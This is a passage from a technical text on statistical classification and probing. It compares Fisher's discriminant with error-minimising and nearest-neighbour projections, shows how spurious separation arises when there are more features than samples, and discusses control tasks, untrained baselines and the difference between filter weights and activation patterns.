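This function is zero at $\lambda = 1$ and rises on both sides, but $g(\lambda)$ and $g(1/\lambda)$ generally differ, so the choice of direction can depend on which class comes first. For example, a direction with a variance ratio of 4 has $g = 0.32$ and one with a ratio of 0.35 has $g = 0.40$, which favours the second. Swapping the classes changes the ratios to 0.25 and 2.86 and the values to 0.81 and 0.20, which favours the first. The first direction gives the lower classification error because its variances differ by the larger factor. Chen and Kortje prove that the order of the classes doesn't matter when all the ratios are above 1 or all are below 1, as happens when one class is noise and the other is the same noise plus an independent signal. They describe finding the best low-dimensional projection for two general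 Gaussian classes as a problem that is still largely unsolved.

### Minimising the error of Gaussian classes

For Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, one can minimise the error itself over single directions, even with many classes. After whitening, each class's scores have variance 1 along any unit vector $v$, and the best cut-offs for equally common classes lie midway between neighbouring averages. With $K$ classes and gaps $g_1, \dots, g_{K-1}$ between neighbours on the line, the error is

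$$\frac2K \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g_i}{2}\right)$$

Each gap is a weighted sum of the entries of $v$ as long as the projected averages keep the same order. When two averages swap places, the list of neighbours changes and so does the formula. Hamsici and Martinez (2008), in *Bayes Optimality in Linear Discriminant Analysis*, show that the directions giving one particular order form a convex region, and that the error is a convex function within it because the graph of $\Phi(-t)$ bends upwards for positive $t$. Unit vectors do not form a convex set, so the search also allows shorter vectors. The best vector still has length 1, because lengthening $v$ widens every gap and so lowers the error. A standard solver can therefore find the best direction for each order, and the best of these is the best overall.

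The projected averages of the three classes, A = (0, 1), B = (0, −1) and C = (10, 0), can fall in three orders, not counting reversals. For the order B, A, C, the lowest error is 14.1%, along roughly (0.53, 0.85), and A, B, C gives the same error by symmetry. With C in the middle, the best direction is vertical and the error is 41.1%. Fisher's first direction, which had an error of 33.3%, lies exactly on the border between the directions that give the first two orders, where the projected averages of A and B coincide. The direction (0.6, 0.8), with an error of 14.4%, was already close to the optimum.

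The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes can have up to 10!/2, or about 1.8 million, which is why Hamsici and Martinez also derive an approximation that needs less computation. To find further directions, they repeat the procedure in the space perpendicular to those already found. This is reasonable, but choosing directions one at a time doesn't guarantee the best pair or triple.

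If the covariances differ, even the best line between two classes requires iteration. *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2017) derives a method called the Gaussian linear discriminant. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the two classes' scores, and let the cut-off lie $z_1$ of the first above class 1's average and $z_2$ of the second below class 2's. The error is $\pi_1\Phi(-z_1) + \pi_2\Phi(-z_2)$, and setting its derivatives to zero gives

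$$w \propto \left(\frac{z_1}{s_1}\Sigma_1 + \frac{z_2}{s_2}\Sigma_2\right)^{-1}\delta$$

This is Fisher's formula with a particular mixture of the two covariance matrices. The mixture depends on $w$ through the scores, so there is no closed-form solution. The algorithm starts from Fisher's weights, solves a quadratic equation for the cut-off, recomputes the mixture and repeats. It can stop at a local minimum or a saddle point. In the equal-means example it can't start, because $\delta$ is zero.

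The paper tests the method on two artificial datasets and ten real ones. The error calculated from the Gaussian formula was lower than for Fisher's discriminant on nine of the twelve and the same on the other three (Shuttle, Pen Digits and Letters). But real data are not Gaussian, and Fisher's discriminant classified more items correctly on two datasets (liver disorders and spam email). A further step adjusts each weight slightly and keeps changes that reduce the number of actual mistakes. With this step, the method beat Fisher's on nine of the ten real datasets, and on the tenth the version without the step did best. The paper is inconsistent about whether this step counts mistakes on the training data or the test data. If it used the test data, the reported accuracies are too high.

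For $K$ classes, one can fit $K-1$ such classifiers in sequence and project onto their directions. These may be too few when the classes have unequal covariances. For example, if two classes differ in variance on two independent features, a classifier needs both features to reach the Bayes error, but $K-1$ gives only one direction.

### A smooth version of the error count

Speech researchers instead made the error count differentiable. *Discriminative learning for minimum error classification* (Juang and Katagiri, 1992) proposed minimum classification error training, which doesn't need to assume any particular distribution for the classes. It works with any classifier that computes a score for each class, such as the distance $D_k$ from an item to a prototype, or typical example, of class $k$.

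For an item of class $c$, the first step is to calculate a misclassification measure:

$$d = D_c - \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne c} D_j^{-\mu}\right]^{-1/\mu}$$

The bracketed term is a kind of average of the distances to the wrong classes, and for large $\mu$ it approaches the smallest of them. A positive $d$ then means that some wrong prototype is nearer than the right one. The second step turns $d$ into a loss between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function:

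$$\ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha d}}$$

The sum of the losses is a smooth approximation to the number of mistakes. The third step moves every parameter of the classifier slightly down the gradient of this sum.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how closely the sigmoid resembles a step. With $\alpha = 10$, an item on the correct side by 0.1 has a loss of 0.27 and a substantial gradient. An item on the wrong side by 3 has a loss of almost exactly 1 and almost no gradient, so moving the boundary slightly barely changes its loss. Mislabelled items and others far on the wrong side therefore have little influence on the boundary, whereas under least squares they can shift it substantially. However, a poor starting point may leave many items on the flat part of the curve, where the gradient is too small to correct them. Katagiri and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees only a local minimum.

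Because the loss is differentiable throughout, the same gradient step can also adjust a projection placed in front of the classifier. Paliwal, Bacchiani and Sagisaka (1995), in *Simultaneous Design of Feature Extractor and Pattern Classifier*, did this for ten English vowels, each described by four frequencies. They replaced the feature vector $x$ with $Tx$, where $T$ is a 4×4 matrix, and assigned each item to the nearest prototype. With $T$ fixed at the identity and class averages as prototypes, the classifier mislabeled 48.2% of the test vowels. Training only the prototypes reduced the error to 36.2%. Training only $T$, applied to both items and prototypes, reduced it to 16.3%, and training $T$ and the prototypes together reduced it to 11.5%.

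These improvements are large, but the baseline is weak. The frequencies that vary most dominate plain distances in the original features. Whitening the data or applying Fisher's discriminant would also have corrected for that, but Paliwal and colleagues didn't include either. In an earlier test by Katagiri and colleagues on five Japanese vowels, the adjustable part was a set of weights on the cepstrum, a list of numbers that summarises the shape of a sound's spectrum. Joint training lowered the test error from 12.7%, for the best fixed set of weights, to 11.3%. The training error fell much further, from 10.9% to 3.2%.

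### Expected nearest-neighbour accuracy

Classifying by distance to a prototype still treats each class as a single cluster. Nearest-neighbour classification avoids this by giving an item the label of the closest training item. One could score a projection by leaving out each training item in turn and counting how often its nearest neighbour has the same label. But this count also changes in jumps, because a tiny change in the projection can give an item a new nearest neighbour.

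Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, made the choice of neighbour random. After projection by a matrix $A$, item $i$ picks item $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\lVert Ax_i - Ax_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert Ax_i - Ax_k\rVert^2}}$$

and takes over its label. The probability that item $i$ gets the right label is the sum of $p_{ij}$ over the items of its own class. Adding these probabilities over all items gives the expected number of correct classifications, which the algorithm maximises by following the gradient with respect to $A$. If $A$ has two rows, the result is a two-dimensional projection.

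Suppose an item has just two neighbours, one of its own class at distance 1 and one of another class at distance 1.2. The probability of picking the neighbour of its own class is 0.61. Tripling every entry of $A$ triples both distances and raises this probability to 0.98. The scale of $A$ therefore determines how many neighbours substantially affect the classification, and the algorithm learns this scale along with the direction.

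The method can find structure that class averages don't reveal. Goldberger and colleagues generated five classes lying on concentric rings in two dimensions, and added a third dimension of pure noise. As in the equal-means example, the classes share a centre, so Fisher's criterion has no useful differences between averages. Neighbourhood components analysis recovered the plane of the rings. It also did consistently better than Fisher's projection on six real datasets, over 40 random splits into training and test data, when items were projected to two dimensions and classified by their single nearest neighbour. The objective isn't convex, so a run can end in a local maximum. Each evaluation also involves every pair of items unless one ignores distant pairs.

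de Bodt and colleagues point out that separating the classes can conflict with preserving the data's most prominent structure. A two-dimensional plot made this way may show the classes as tidy islands even when most of the variation in the data has nothing to do with them.

### Gains over Fisher's method on real data

Herrera-Esposito and Burge provide one of the more useful comparisons, because they fitted projections with several criteria and then applied the same quadratic classifier to all of them. Besides the Bhattacharyya distance, they maximised the Hellinger distance, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-d_B}}$. For one dataset they also included an existing method that directly maximises the accuracy of a Gaussian classifier. Converted to error rates, some of their results are:

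| Data (dimensions kept) | Fisher | Bhattacharyya | Hellinger | Direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed house numbers (8) | 65.2% | 33.7% | 31.9% | – |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (4) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 13.4% | – |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (8) | 9.9% | 9.2% | 6.8% | – |
| Videos of moving textures (8) | 71.9% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Recordings from visual cortex (4) | 6.2% | 6.8% | 3.9% | – |

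The gains are largest where class averages carry little information. House numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, so the average image of a 3 looks much like the average image of a 7. The videos show textures moving at 41 different speeds, and the average video is nearly the same at every speed. MNIST digits are always white on black, so their averages are quite distinct, and the Bhattacharyya criterion gained nothing on them with four dimensions. On the neural recordings it did slightly worse than Fisher's method. A third criterion, the Fisher-Rao distance, which adds up small differences in distinguishability along a path from one distribution to the other, also did worse than Fisher's method on MNIST, with errors of 20.0% for four dimensions and 10.3% for eight.

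The Hellinger distance is an increasing function of the Bhattacharyya distance, so the two criteria select the same projection when there are only two classes. With more classes, they can select different projections because the Bhattacharyya criterion gives more weight to distant pairs. For example, if the averages of one pair of classes are 1 standard deviation apart and those of another pair are 8 apart, the Bhattacharyya distances are in the ratio 1 to 64 and the Hellinger distances about 1 to 3. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so moving well-separated classes farther apart barely increases it.

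Small reported gains are hard to interpret without the size of the test set. Guo and colleagues fitted a projection for images by minimising a Bhattacharyya bound and compared it with a version of Fisher's method for images. Accuracy on the Yale face dataset rose from 83.3% to 85.0%, a difference of one photograph out of 60 (four for each of 15 people). On Coil100, a set of object photographs, it rose from 72.0% to 74.3%, or seven images out of 300. A projection computed without labels matched the Bhattacharyya method on the faces and classified only one fewer Coil100 image correctly.

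### A fitted subspace has no preferred axes

When a projection has two or more directions, the Bayes error depends only on the subspace they span, so it gives no basis for interpreting each direction separately. Suppose a projection $B$ turns $x$ into $y = Bx$, and replace $y$ by $y' = Ty$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix. Since $y$ and $y'$ can each be computed from the other, they allow the same classification rules and have the same Bayes error. $T$ can rotate the axes, stretch them or make them oblique. Chen and Kortje use this argument for the Kullback-Leibler divergence to show that one can always choose perpendicular axes without losing anything.

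Four equally common classes of sentences (past singular, past plural, present singular and present plural) might have averages at (±2, ±2) in a two-dimensional projection of a network's activations, with tense on the horizontal axis and number on the vertical. If each class has variance 1 in every direction, the error in the plane is 4.5%. Rotating the axes by 45° doesn't change that error, but the first axis now has past singular at one end, present plural at the other, and the remaining two classes together in the middle. Someone who saw only that axis would describe it quite differently. It would also seem more useful, because the error from the first axis alone falls from 51.1% to 32.9%.

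The objective of neighbourhood components analysis depends on distances between projected items, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged, but stretching them changes it. Eigenvalue methods, by contrast, return a definite list of directions, and analysts often treat the first as the most important. Boonstra and colleagues object that a large eigenvalue need not mean a low error. For two classes, they propose ranking directions by the size of a t-statistic, which is the difference between the classes' average scores divided by its standard error. This generally improved classification in their simulations and data. The ranking wouldn't help in the equal-means example, where the population difference is zero on both features.

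The error can determine only the subspace, and that subspace depends on what the projection has to preserve. Suppose the sign of one feature determines which class is more likely, and the sign of a second determines whether the more likely class has a probability of 60% or 90%. The first feature alone gives the lowest possible error, 25%, but predicting the probabilities takes both. *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, minimising the error takes as many dimensions as preserving the best guess of the class, while minimising cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, takes as many as preserving the probabilities.

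Because the axes can be changed freely, fitting the same projection twice can also give different directions. Herrera-Esposito and Burge found that their directions varied considerably between random starting points and became consistent only after they added a small constant to the projected variances. That constant makes the criterion depend on the choice of axes, so agreement between the later runs is no evidence that the individual axes correspond to anything in the classes.

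## Separation produced by too few samples

The worked examples so far mostly used known means and covariances, but with real data we have to estimate them. If there are more features than samples, the fitted projection can separate classes that don't differ at all. For example, if we record activations with 4,096 entries for 200 sentences and label each sentence by coin toss, a linear probe can classify all 200 correctly.

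### How many labellings a linear rule can fit

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of ways of dividing $n$ points into two classes that a linear rule with $d$ adjustable numbers can separate perfectly, and add one more point. For some labellings of the old points, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so the labelling becomes two. For all other labellings, the old points determine which side the new one is on. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings double, and

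$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. Orhan counts boundaries through the origin, where $d$ is the number of features, and a free threshold adds one to $d$. In a plane, a line with a free threshold can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce are those that put opposite corners in the same class.

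With 4,096 features and a free threshold, $d = 4{,}097$. Every labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position is linearly separable, as are half of all labellings of 8,194 such points. The separable fraction falls abruptly, from 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

According to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an account by pattern-recognition researchers, Cover's result led to a rule of thumb of using at most half as many features as samples. Meaningless labels still look predictable at that ratio. If $p$ features are pure noise, least squares fitted to $n$ samples has an average $R^2$ of $p/(n-1)$, which is about one half when $p = n/2$. That corresponds to a gap of 2 standard deviations between the classes and a training error of 16%. Even with ten times as many samples as features, the training error is about 37% instead of 50%.

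### Data piling

With no more than 4,097 points in general position, a projection can separate the classes and also send all the training items of each class to a single value. Suppose we require $w^\top x_i + b$ to equal +1 for every item in one class and −1 for every item in the other. This gives one equation per item, and an exact solution always exists because there are no more equations than unknowns. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, show that infinitely many directions can have this property, and they study the one that puts the two values farthest apart.

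The within-class scatter along such a direction is zero, so Fisher's ratio has a zero denominator and $S_W$ has no inverse. *Double data piling leads to perfect classification* (Chang, Ahn and Jung, 2021) describes Ahn and Marron's direction as a natural extension of Fisher's discriminant. Among unit vectors with zero within-class scatter, it gives the largest gap between the class averages.

If the 200 activations are independent noise with variance 1 in every entry, and the coin assigns each label to 100 sentences, the two values are typically 8.8 apart. A plot of the training data shows two spikes with nothing between them. New sentences, whatever their labels, are spread around the midpoint in a single group with a standard deviation of 1.

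The difference of means separates these sentences almost as well, though it doesn't pile the data up. The two class averages differ by chance in each entry, and the squared difference is 0.02 on average. Over 4,096 entries, the squared differences add up to about 82, so the class averages are about 9.1 apart, while the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1.

Now suppose the true means do differ, by 3 standard deviations. The Bayes error is 6.7%, but the gap in the training plot only widens from 9.1 to 9.5. The fitted difference of means misclassifies 32% of new sentences, because most of its length is still noise. With 2,000 training sentences the error would be 14%, and with 20,000 it would be 7.5%. So when samples are scarce, held-out error can be far above the Bayes error, and a high held-out error doesn't prove that the information is missing.

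A rule that separates the training data perfectly can also predict well. Chang and colleagues show that when the data vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, the training data can reveal another direction on which independent test data also pile up by class. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) connects this to benign overfitting, in which a rule fits its training data perfectly and still works on new data.

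Criteria that use each class's covariance need even more data. Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022), in *On unsupervised projections and second order signals*, compared principal component analysis with the projection that minimises the Bhattacharyya bound on classes that differ in covariance. At moderate sample sizes, principal component analysis still preserved the difference, but the Bhattacharyya projection did not, because of errors in the estimated covariance matrices.

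### Spurious groups in other sciences

Biologists who study the shapes of bones often have more measurements than specimens, so they can't compute Fisher's discriminant. Many have used between-group principal component analysis instead. It computes the principal components of the group averages and plots every specimen on them. With two groups, the only component lies along the difference of means.

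Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, tested the method on 30 simulated specimens with 300 variables of independent noise. He divided the specimens, in order, into three groups of ten. The plot showed three tight, well-separated clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle, and so did twelve repetitions with fresh noise. The separation follows from the same calculation as for the coin-toss labels. With groups of ten, the squared difference between two group averages is about 0.2 per variable, or 60 over 300 variables. The clusters are therefore about 7.7 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Bookstein withdrew his earlier recommendation of the method.

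He also found that unequal group sizes cause a second problem. The average of a small group is noisier, so it tends to lie farther from the overall average, and the first axis often separates the smallest group from the rest. A biologist could easily conclude that a rare species is unusual when the separation comes only from its small sample.

Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, varied the number of variables while keeping three groups of 40 specimens. For independent noise, the expected share of the variance in the plot that lies between groups is

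$$\frac{p}{p + g(m-1)}$$

with $p$ variables and $g$ groups of $m$ specimens. This share is 9% for 12 variables, 51% for 120 and 75% for 360. In the full set of variables, the groups account for only 1.7% of the variance on average, however many variables there are. The plot exaggerates the differences because it keeps all the variation between the averages but only two dimensions of the variation within groups.

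Cardini and colleagues also simulated data with the covariances of real marmot jaws and vervet monkey skulls. The false separation was weaker, especially for the marmots, where ten principal components account for 90% of the variance. A network's activations are also correlated, so the difference of means should exaggerate their separation less than it does for independent noise. Correlation doesn't change Cover's result, however, because stretching or shearing the space doesn't change which labellings a linear rule can fit. The number of such labellings stays the same unless some features are exact linear combinations of others.

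Discriminant analysis has the same weakness. Cardini and colleagues quote a 2011 study by Kovarovic and others, which found that adding random numbers as predictors can increase the separation in a discriminant plot. In chemistry, the usual tool is partial least squares discriminant analysis, which finds weighted sums that vary strongly with the class labels. Bookstein shows that partial least squares against group membership gives the same picture as between-group principal component analysis. *From Samples to Insights into Metabolism*, a review of methods for measuring small molecules in blood and tissue, warns that the technique can separate classes even in random data. This risk is routine in the field, where a typical study has tens to hundreds of samples and thousands to tens of thousands of molecular features, according to *Urinary metabolomics profile in children with ureteropelvic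 junction obstruction*.

### Held-out data and shuffled labels

Testing a projection on held-out data shows whether it fits only accidents of the training sample. With the coin-toss labels, a projection that separated the training sentences perfectly would be about 50% accurate on new ones. Every step that uses the labels must leave out the held-out items. If an analyst computed Bookstein's two axes from all 30 specimens and cross-validated only a classifier within the plot, the classifier would seem almost perfect. Cardini and colleagues therefore recommend cross-validating in the full space of variables. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, propose cross-validating the plot itself.

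Leaving items out doesn't expose false separation if one only checks whether the picture stays the same. Bookstein omitted each of his 30 specimens in turn and redrew the plot from the other 29. The clusters hardly moved, and the standard errors of their positions were below 0.2, because the algorithm consistently produces the triangle. A useful test would project the omitted specimen into the plot made from the other 29 and check whether it lands in its own group.

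Small test sets and repeated attempts can also produce misleading results. With 40 held-out sentences and two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. An analyst who probes 32 layers and reports the best accuracy should expect about 66% from guessing alone, if the layers' results are independent.

Shuffling the labels shows what the whole procedure, including any choice of layer, would produce if the labels had no connection with the features. The analyst repeats the procedure with many random shuffles and counts how often the result is at least as good as with the original labels. If 9 of 999 shuffles do at least as well, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

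*Evaluating cardiovascular risk in metabolic steatosis with precision medicine non-invasive approaches* uses two test statistics, prediction accuracy during training and the ratio of between-class to within-class distance. With 200 samples and 4,096 features, training accuracy can reach 100% on every shuffle of the labels, so it can't distinguish even a strong real signal from chance. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem.

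*Stratum-specific serum metabolic reprogramming in Saanen goats with graded Brucella serological reactivity* reports both kinds of figure for blood samples from goats with different levels of antibodies to a bacterium. With the real labels, partial least squares accounted for 98–99% of the variance in the training labels. An extrapolation from 1,000 shuffles put the figure at 90–93% for labels unrelated to the real ones. This suggests that the models overfit heavily, although the paper concludes that they don't. The evidence for a real difference between the goats comes from the cross-validated equivalent, $Q^2$, which was between 0.54 and 0.84 for the real labels and about −0.6 for unrelated ones. A negative $Q^2$ means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average label.

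Bookstein also objects more generally to permutation tests on such data. His 30 specimens can be divided into three groups of ten in about 925 billion ways, and he argues that each gives the same triangle in a different plane. If the test statistic is the direction of an axis, the original grouping can look highly significant because each shuffle's axes point in a different direction. If the statistic is the size of the gap between groups, the test correctly shows the original grouping to be no better than the others.

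Neither held-out data nor shuffling can tell the labelled property from another feature that varies with it throughout the dataset.

### Control tasks

Held-out sentences contain many of the same words as the training sentences, so a probe for parts of speech could do well without using any grammatical information. It could identify each word from its activation and predict the tag that the word usually had in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have no grammatical meaning, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus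 its accuracy on the control task.

The probes were either linear models or small neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The activations came from two layers of ELMo, a language model released in 2018, and from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. There were 45 possible tags.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
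| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the neural network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it is much better at memorising random ones. Its small advantage is therefore weak evidence of grammatical information that the linear probe missed. The linear probe also memorises a great deal. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10, so that it uses only a ten-dimensional projection, lowered its accuracy to 64.0% on random tags but only to 97.0% on real ones. Dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training and was then the most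 popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. Its probe, which prompts a language model to report the property, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The criticism seems right. A word's random tag follows from its identity, which the activations encode, so accuracy on random tags reflects how readable word identity is as well as how much the probe can memorise. Low selectivity therefore suggests memorisation but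 doesn't prove it.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching, which means copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run, will succeed. Patches from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another.

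### Untrained networks and random features

A probe can pass all of these tests on a network that has learned nothing. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a probe on an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy on real tags because the network's activations still depended on the words. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general reason, which is that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features of an input can approximate almost any smooth property of that input. The number of features the proof requires is inversely proportional to the squared error allowed. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, linear decoding was nearly perfect from an untrained network with about 100 features.

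They then drew cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, 10,000 in each of two styles, and used probes to predict the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. On activations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the held-out $R^2$ was 0.91. It was 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights, so training had made the positions easier to predict. But ResNet-50 scored 0.93 when trained and 0.95 when untrained. A linear probe on the shrunken images, with no network, reached 0.995.

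An untrained baseline tests whether the architecture and the input alone explain a probe's accuracy, provided that the baseline's probe is fitted fairly. In an earlier version of the DINOv3 comparison, both probes used the same fixed ridge penalty, and the untrained network's $R^2$ was only 0.33. Its activations vary much less than the trained network's, so the penalty restricted its probe more.

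Training can change a network's activations even when accuracy stays the same. Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the positions. In their simulation, the trained and untrained networks both had a forward $R^2$ of 1.00 at the largest width. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for an untrained one, whose activations varied mostly nonlinearly with the two quantities, which a linear regression misses. For DINOv3 on the cartoon scenes, the reverse $R^2$ rose from 0.02 before training to 0.19 after.

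Another test trains a probe on one drawing style and applies it to the other. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.46 with trained weights and 0.10 with random ones.

Neither test is a general measure of what a network has learned. The untrained ResNet-50 transferred between styles better than the trained one, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.27. On 3D Shapes, a set of images that each show one object in a plain room, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.67 for an untrained DINOv3 and 0.11 for the trained model. A few simple properties account for most of the variation in those pixels, so a random network that stays close to its input gets a high score. Kutluozen and colleagues so treat a low score as evidence that the activations are not mostly a linear function of the chosen properties, but don't treat a high score as proof that they are.

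None of these safeguards involves the part of the model after the probed layer, so a gender probe would do equally well on all of them for both résumé screeners. Passing them all shows that the activations contain information about gender, but it doesn't show that the model relies on it.

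## What the weights mean: filters and patterns

Even when a probe separates two classes on held-out data and passes the other tests, its largest weights may not show where in the activation the class information sits. In the two-feature example, Fisher's formula gave a weight of −0.8 to a feature with the same distribution in both classes. Such a feature is called a *suppressor*. It carries no class information alone, but it helps a classifier cancel noise in another feature.

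### Reading a signal and locating it

Neuroscientists often fit linear classifiers to recordings from many electrodes and then draw the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show how such a map can mislead with only two electrodes. The first picks up the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

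$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second electrode records none of the signal. A surgeon who used a map of these weights to plan an operation could cut in the wrong place.

Even the larger weight can be misleading about which features differ between the classes. In another of their examples, two Gaussian classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first feature and identical averages on the second, and Fisher's weights are (1, 2). The large second weight is still useful because it reduces the error from 6.9% to 1.0%. A weight of zero can also be misleading, as in the special case that Cai and Liu describe, where the weights are (1, 0) even though the class averages differ on both features.

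Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector $w$ a *filter*, because it reads a signal out of the data and cancels noise as it does so. Each weight reflects both jobs, and nobody can tell from the weights alone how much is due to which. To locate the signal, they turn the question round and ask how the data move when the signal changes. The answer is a second vector $a$, the *pattern*, in the model

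$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat s = w^\top x$$

where $x$ and $\hat s$ are measured from their averages and $\varepsilon$ is whatever part of the data is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ gives

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

Each entry of $a$ is the slope from a regression of one feature on the score. For the two electrodes, with $s$ and $d$ independent,

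$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

and dividing by the variance of the score, $\sigma_s^2$, gives the pattern (1, 0). Only the first electrode records the signal, and the pattern shows it.

When there are several filters, stored as the columns of a matrix $W$, the patterns are the columns of $A = \mathrm{Cov}(x)\,W\,\mathrm{Cov}(W^\top x)^{-1}$. These patterns depend on the arbitrary choice of axes in the fitted subspace, because replacing the scores $y = W^\top x$ with $Ty$, where $T$ is an invertible matrix, changes the patterns to $AT^{-1}$.

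### The pattern of Fisher's discriminant is the difference of means

For two equally common classes, the covariance of all the data is $\Sigma + \frac14\delta\delta^\top$. Multiplying it by Fisher's weights gives

$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top\right)\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + \tfrac{\Delta^2}{4}\right)\delta$$

so the pattern points along the difference of means. In the two-feature example, the filter is (1, −0.8) and the pattern is (1, 0). The second entry vanishes because the covariance of 0.8 with the first feature exactly offsets the weight of −0.8.

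The filter and the pattern point in the same direction only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which is also when ignoring correlations does no harm. If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the corresponding weight times that feature's variance, so the weights have the right signs and zeros but possibly the wrong sizes.

A pattern describes the score it was computed from, so a poor score gives a poor pattern. In this example, Fisher's rule with a penalty of $\gamma = 1$ has the filter (1, −0.4) and the pattern (1, 0.43). Using the first feature alone as the score gives the pattern (1, 0.64). Both patterns have a nonzero entry for the suppressor because both scores still contain some of the noise it shares with the first feature. Haufe and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest using an unbiased estimate of decoding accuracy to judge whether a pattern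 is worth interpreting.

Using the labels in place of the score avoids the problem. The covariance of the features with any two-valued label is a multiple of $\delta$, so this pattern can be computed from the two class averages without a classifier. Each entry of the pattern therefore depends on a single feature and reflects only the difference between that feature's class averages. In the example of two classes with equal means but unequal variances, the pattern is zero even though the second feature is informative.

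Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an 8×8 grid to test how well filters and patterns locate a known signal. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They fitted classifiers to 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and correlated the resulting filter and pattern maps with the signal's true map. The patterns reached correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The filters reached 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty that shrinks all weights.

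Every filter had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights hardly varied between datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. The covariance of each channel with the label did as well as the patterns, but the correlation did worse, at 0.87, because it divides by the channel's total variability, which the disturbance inflated in the upper left corner.

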